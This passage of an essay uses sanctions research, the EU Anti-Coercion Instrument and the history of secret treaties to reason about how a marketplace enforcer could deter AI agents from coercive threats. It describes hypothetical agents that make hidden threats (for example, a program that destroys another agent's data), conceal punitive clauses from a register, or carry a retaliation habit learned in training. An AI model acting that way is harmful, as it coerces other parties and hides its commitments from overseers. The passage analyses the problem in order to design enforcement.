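| Environmental protection | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All three | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would have found 25 successes and missed 90. The difference is statistically significant for labour standards, environmental protection and the combined total, but narrowly misses even the 10% level for trade. Following through on a threat can still work. Some targets changed their environmental policies within days of the first sanctions, apparently because they had thought the threat was a bluff.

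The definition of a case matters just as much outside these regulatory disputes. One dataset listed five cases of Russia imposing sanctions on other countries in the 1990s, with a success rate of 40%. When Drezner included threats, he found 39 cases and a success rate of 59%.

### How better threats can look worse

A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a government wants something from 150 others. Fifty comply before it says anything, because they guess what would happen if they refused. It threatens the other 100, and 50 yield at once. It backs down against 10 of the rest and imposes sanctions on the remaining 40. Ten of those 40 then yield, having wrongly thought it was bluffing.

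| What a researcher counts | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed sanctions | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All stated threats | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Stated and unstated threats | 150 | 110 | 73% |

Now suppose the government's threats become more convincing, so the ten targets that held out too long yield at once. The government then imposes sanctions on only 30 targets, and none of them yields. The success rate of imposed sanctions falls from 25% to zero, although the government still gets its way in 110 cases out of 150.

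An enforcer that monitored AI agents by counting acts of retaliation would see a drop from 40 to 30 and might think its ban on threats was working. It also couldn't correct the count with a fixed multiplier, because the ratio of disputes to sanctions varies by type of dispute. Drezner's cases include 3.25 disputes for every one that ended in sanctions, but the ratio was 2 for environmental disputes and almost 6 for trade disputes.

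### A dataset that includes threats

Researchers built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset to address this problem. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a version with 1,412 cases. The sender imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened sanctions in the other 567.

The success rate depends on what counts as success. The target gave in partly or fully in 384 cases, which is 27% of all cases, or 37.5% of the 1,024 with a known outcome. If negotiated settlements also count, there are 576 successes, and the rates rise to 41% and 56%.

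TIES supports Drezner less strongly than his own data do. Of the 576 successes, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions began. If every unknown outcome counts as a failure, 46% of the cases that stopped at a threat succeeded, compared with 37% of those that went on to sanctions. Even this gap may be partly an artefact, because unresolved disputes count as failures and probably involve sanctions more often than threats alone.

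Morgan and colleagues found their cases by searching news archives and indexes for words such as "embargoes" and "asset freezes". Their data therefore omit threats made in private unless a journalist reported them. If the researchers found no mention of a threat for a year, they recorded the dispute as over. But the reports could have stopped because the threatening state lost interest or because the target quietly gave in.

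Standing threats were harder to count. American law provides for sanctions against any country that explodes a nuclear device or sponsors terrorism, so in a sense the United States is always threatening everyone. Counting all of these threats would make threats look extremely effective, because most governments never wanted to do either. The researchers decided to open a case only when a country broke the conditions. That avoids the exaggeration but leaves out any government that wanted a bomb and gave up the idea because of the law.

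An enforcer would face the same choice with an agent that publishes a rule for punishing refusals. It could treat every partner that complied as a victim, which would include many that were happy with the deal, or it could wait for a refusal and miss every partner that complied out of fear. It needs to know which partners would have acted differently without the rule, and it can't learn that by counting threats.

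### Policies that governments drop in advance

Some targets give in before anyone has threatened them. *How China's silent coercion has Europe sanctioning itself*, from the foreign policy think tank ECFR, argues that this is happening in Europe. If European officials drop a policy because they expect retaliation, China gets what it wants without using any of its measures, and the trade figures don't change. ECFR points out that most people judge Chinese economic pressure by its effect on trade, which has often been brief. When China restricted Australian barley, wine and beef in 2020, for example, many exporters found other buyers.

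The argument is plausible but hard to test. Governments also abandon trade measures because they are expensive or because member states disagree, and an official who fears retaliation may prefer to give one of these reasons in public. Researchers could look for drafts that officials weakened after discussing Chinese retaliation, but they would miss ideas that nobody dared to write down.

### A law that treats a threat as coercion

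The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument, could serve as a model for an enforcer. It covers any country outside the union that "applies or threatens to apply" a measure affecting trade or investment. The country must be trying to make the union or a member state adopt, change or abandon a particular act, and thereby interfering in that party's legitimate sovereign choices. Omissions count as measures, so withholding an export licence can be coercion.

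This definition takes as its baseline a government's right to make its own decisions where international law leaves it free to do so, and coercion is pressure on those decisions. Threatening tariffs to make a member state keep an existing treaty obligation therefore differs from threatening them to get a new concession, just as a lender demanding repayment differs from an extortionist.

The European Commission, the union's executive, examines the facts, and the Council, which represents the member states, decides whether there is coercion. They must consider five factors:

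- how severe, frequent, lasting and broad the measure is, and how much pressure it creates
- whether the country has a pattern of such interference, including against countries outside the union
- how far the measure intrudes on an area of sovereignty
- whether the country has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised, such as human rights or climate change
- whether it first made serious attempts to settle the matter in good faith

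The second factor lets the Commission use a country's past conduct as evidence, much as Italian prosecutors use a group's reputation. The preamble adds that a threat must be credible, which excludes bluster. A marketplace that copied this requirement for AI agents would risk missing faint threats, which can be enough to enforce small demands.

The Commission's examination should normally take no more than four months. It can use information from companies and trade unions, and it must protect their identities when necessary, which should reassure frightened witnesses. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm the finding, normally within eight to ten weeks. The EU then asks the other country to stop and offers talks. The Commission can adopt countermeasures only if these steps fail, and it needs the approval of a committee of member states.

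When the coercion consists only of a threat, the union's countermeasures apply only from the day the other country carries it out. If the target gives in first, the other country gets its concession without facing countermeasures, though the union can still condemn the threat publicly.

The condition makes sense if the aim is to help the target resist. By adopting countermeasures in advance, the union makes a defensive commitment, like Bob's button: "if you do this to us, we will do that to you". An enforcer that wanted to make threats unprofitable would also have to act when the target has given in.

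### Why nobody had used it

As of 19 November 2026, the union had never used the instrument, according to the Armenian news report *ԵՄ հանձնաժողովը դիտարկում է կանոնակարգի փոփոխությունը՝ Չինաստանին ավելի արագ հակահարված տալու համար* (mitk.am, 2026). In January, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to use it after President Trump threatened to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. The Commission did not do so, and Trump later softened his threat.

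The EU wrote the regulation partly to deter coercion, but deterrence alone cannot explain why it has not been used. ECFR describes several explicit Chinese threats against European policies in a single month.

Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the real obstacle is political. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, Schaupp's longer paper for the trade policy research group GTPO, attributes much of the problem to the Council's vote. A finding of coercion needs the support of 15 of the 27 EU member states, representing 65% of the population. GTPO collected 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest directly affected only seven states, and 12 states do not appear in the data. The finding itself imposes no penalty on the other country, but governments that haven't been targeted may vote against it because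 they already fear retaliation.

The paper proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control over the response. Published indicators would oblige the Commission to open an examination, so it couldn't avoid awkward cases. France and Germany have asked for a separate, faster instrument that the Commission could use unless a qualified majority of states voted to block it.

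A marketplace for AI agents could make the same mistake if its members voted on whether one of them had made a threat. Most members would gain nothing from finding that it had, and some would depend on the accused for business. An investigator who reports the facts without needing their votes would be less exposed to this pressure, although members could still refuse to pay for the investigation.

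### Secret treaties and the duty to register

Hidden commitments between states are often secret treaties. Before the First World War, European governments routinely concealed the terms of their alliances from rivals and from their own parliaments, and they continued to do so during the war. In the Treaty of London of 1915, Britain, France and Russia secretly promised Italy territory, including part of the Adriatic coast, if it entered the war on their side. After the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, they found this and other secret treaties in the Russian archives and published them. Many people already blamed secret alliances for the war, and in January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson put "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" first among his Fourteen Points.

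Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant required members to register every new treaty with the League's secretariat, which would publish it. No treaty was binding until it was registered.

If an unregistered treaty was not binding, the penalty would let a government escape an inconvenient promise by pointing out that it was never registered. Lawyers disagreed about whether such a treaty was void or only unenforceable through the League.

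The United Nations Charter of 1945 set a milder penalty. Article 102 keeps the duty to register, but a party to an unregistered treaty loses only the right to invoke it before UN organs, including the International Court of Justice. The treaty still binds the governments that signed it. In a 1994 ruling on a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the court confirmed that failing to register an agreement, or registering it late, does not affect its validity.

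### Do governments keep secret promises?

The evidence on alliances doesn't settle whether governments break secret promises more often than public ones. One would expect them to, because a government that breaks a secret promise may lose only its partner's trust, while breaking a public one risks its reputation with everyone. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell found in 2000 that governments had kept about three quarters of the alliance commitments tested by war between 1816 and 1944. In 2018, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 and found a rate of only about half. Neither average separates secret promises from public ones.

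Simply comparing public and secret alliances could also mislead, for the same reason as counting imposed sanctions. An attacker that knows about a strong alliance will probably leave its members alone, so the public alliances tested in war tend to be those that look weak. An attacker can't avoid an alliance it doesn't know about, so strong and weak secret alliances are both tested. Secret promises could then appear more reliable than public ones even if governments took both equally seriously. Historians may also be more likely to discover a secret promise that a government kept, since sending an army leaves more evidence than staying at home.

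If two agents often deal with each other, each has a reason to honour a hidden agreement even when nobody else is watching. An enforcer should therefore not dismiss such an agreement by assuming they would break it.

### Threats that need no court

If others refuse to recognise a secret commitment, the effect depends on whether its maker needs their help. Italy needed that help at the 1919 peace conference. Wilson, whose country had never signed the secret Treaty of London, refused to be bound by it, and Italy failed to get most of the Adriatic coast it had been promised.

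In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union announced a non-aggression pact and added a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. The Soviet Union still belonged to the League, so it had a duty to register the protocol. The two governments needed no outside help to carry it out because they used their own armies. That September, the Soviet government demanded military bases in Estonia and threatened to use force, and Estonia agreed. Germany was not going to help Estonia, because the protocol had placed it in the Soviet sphere. A ruling that the protocol was void would not have protected Estonia.

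The same distinction applies to the commitments that Alice's agent might hide from a marketplace.

| Alice's hidden commitment if Bob refuses | Whose help she needs | Effect of refusing to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Seize a deposit that the marketplace holds for Bob | The marketplace's | She can't carry it out |
| Have Carol stop supplying Bob, in return for a later payment | Carol's | Carol may not trust her to pay |
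| Destroy Bob's data with a program on her own computer | Nobody's | None |

Refusing recognition can slightly weaken even the last of these threats, because Bob is less willing to pay if nobody will enforce Alice's promise to leave him alone afterwards. But Alice gains nothing by ruining Bob once he has paid, so he may believe her promise even if no court will enforce it.

Voiding unregistered commitments could therefore hurt honest agents more than threateners. An agent that lent money and forgot to register the loan would lose its claim, while Alice could still run her program.

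### Making concealment the offence

An enforcer could keep the duty to register but change the penalty, and punish an agent's owner for hiding a commitment whether or not it was a threat. A breach of the duty is easier to prove than a threat, because the enforcer needs only Alice's commitment and the register. To prove a threat, it would have to establish what Bob was entitled to and show that her commitment would leave him worse off.

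Whether an enforcer must prove a threat or concealment affects how large the penalty has to be. Suppose, using invented rates, that a hidden threat earns $1,000 and the enforcer discovers one in ten. If it can then prove that the commitment was a threat 30% of the time, the penalty must exceed about $33,000 to make such threats unprofitable on average. If it can prove concealment 90% of the time, the penalty only has to exceed about $11,000. Smaller penalties also do less damage when the enforcer makes a mistake.

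A duty to register commitments doesn't help the enforcer find hidden ones. The Bolsheviks were able to publish the Treaty of London because they had seized an archive. An enforcer would still depend on inspections, leaks and targets willing to share what Alice had shown them. Treating concealment as an offence could make the targets' evidence more useful, because a copy of Alice's program that Bob can prove is hers would establish the offence even if he refused to say why he paid.

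The duty to register has to depend on a commitment's form. If owners had to register only threats, the argument about baselines would return, because Alice could say that she had honestly considered hers an offer. The rule could instead require owners to register any binding commitment under which another agent loses money, data or service because of a choice that agent makes. That would include loans, cancellation fees and defensive commitments like Bob's button, so registering a commitment would not be an admission of guilt. The marketplace could register its standard contracts automatically to save honest owners the work.

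A register can also mislead if its entries are incomplete. Germany and the Soviet Union published only the harmless part of their 1939 agreement, and an agent's owner could likewise register an ordinary supply contract but hide the clause that punishes refusal. The penalty should therefore cover incomplete entries as well as missing ones. The League published treaties so that the public could judge them, but an enforcer may prefer to keep entries confidential, as it may with agents' programs, because publishing them could make Alice's threats more convincing.

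The duty to register commitments works best for those that somebody wrote down. If an agent picked up a habit of retaliation in training and its owner doesn't know about it, punishing the owner for concealment would be unfair. The enforcer could require the owner to test how the agent responds to refusals and register the results. That would at least make it an offence to discover such a habit and not report it.
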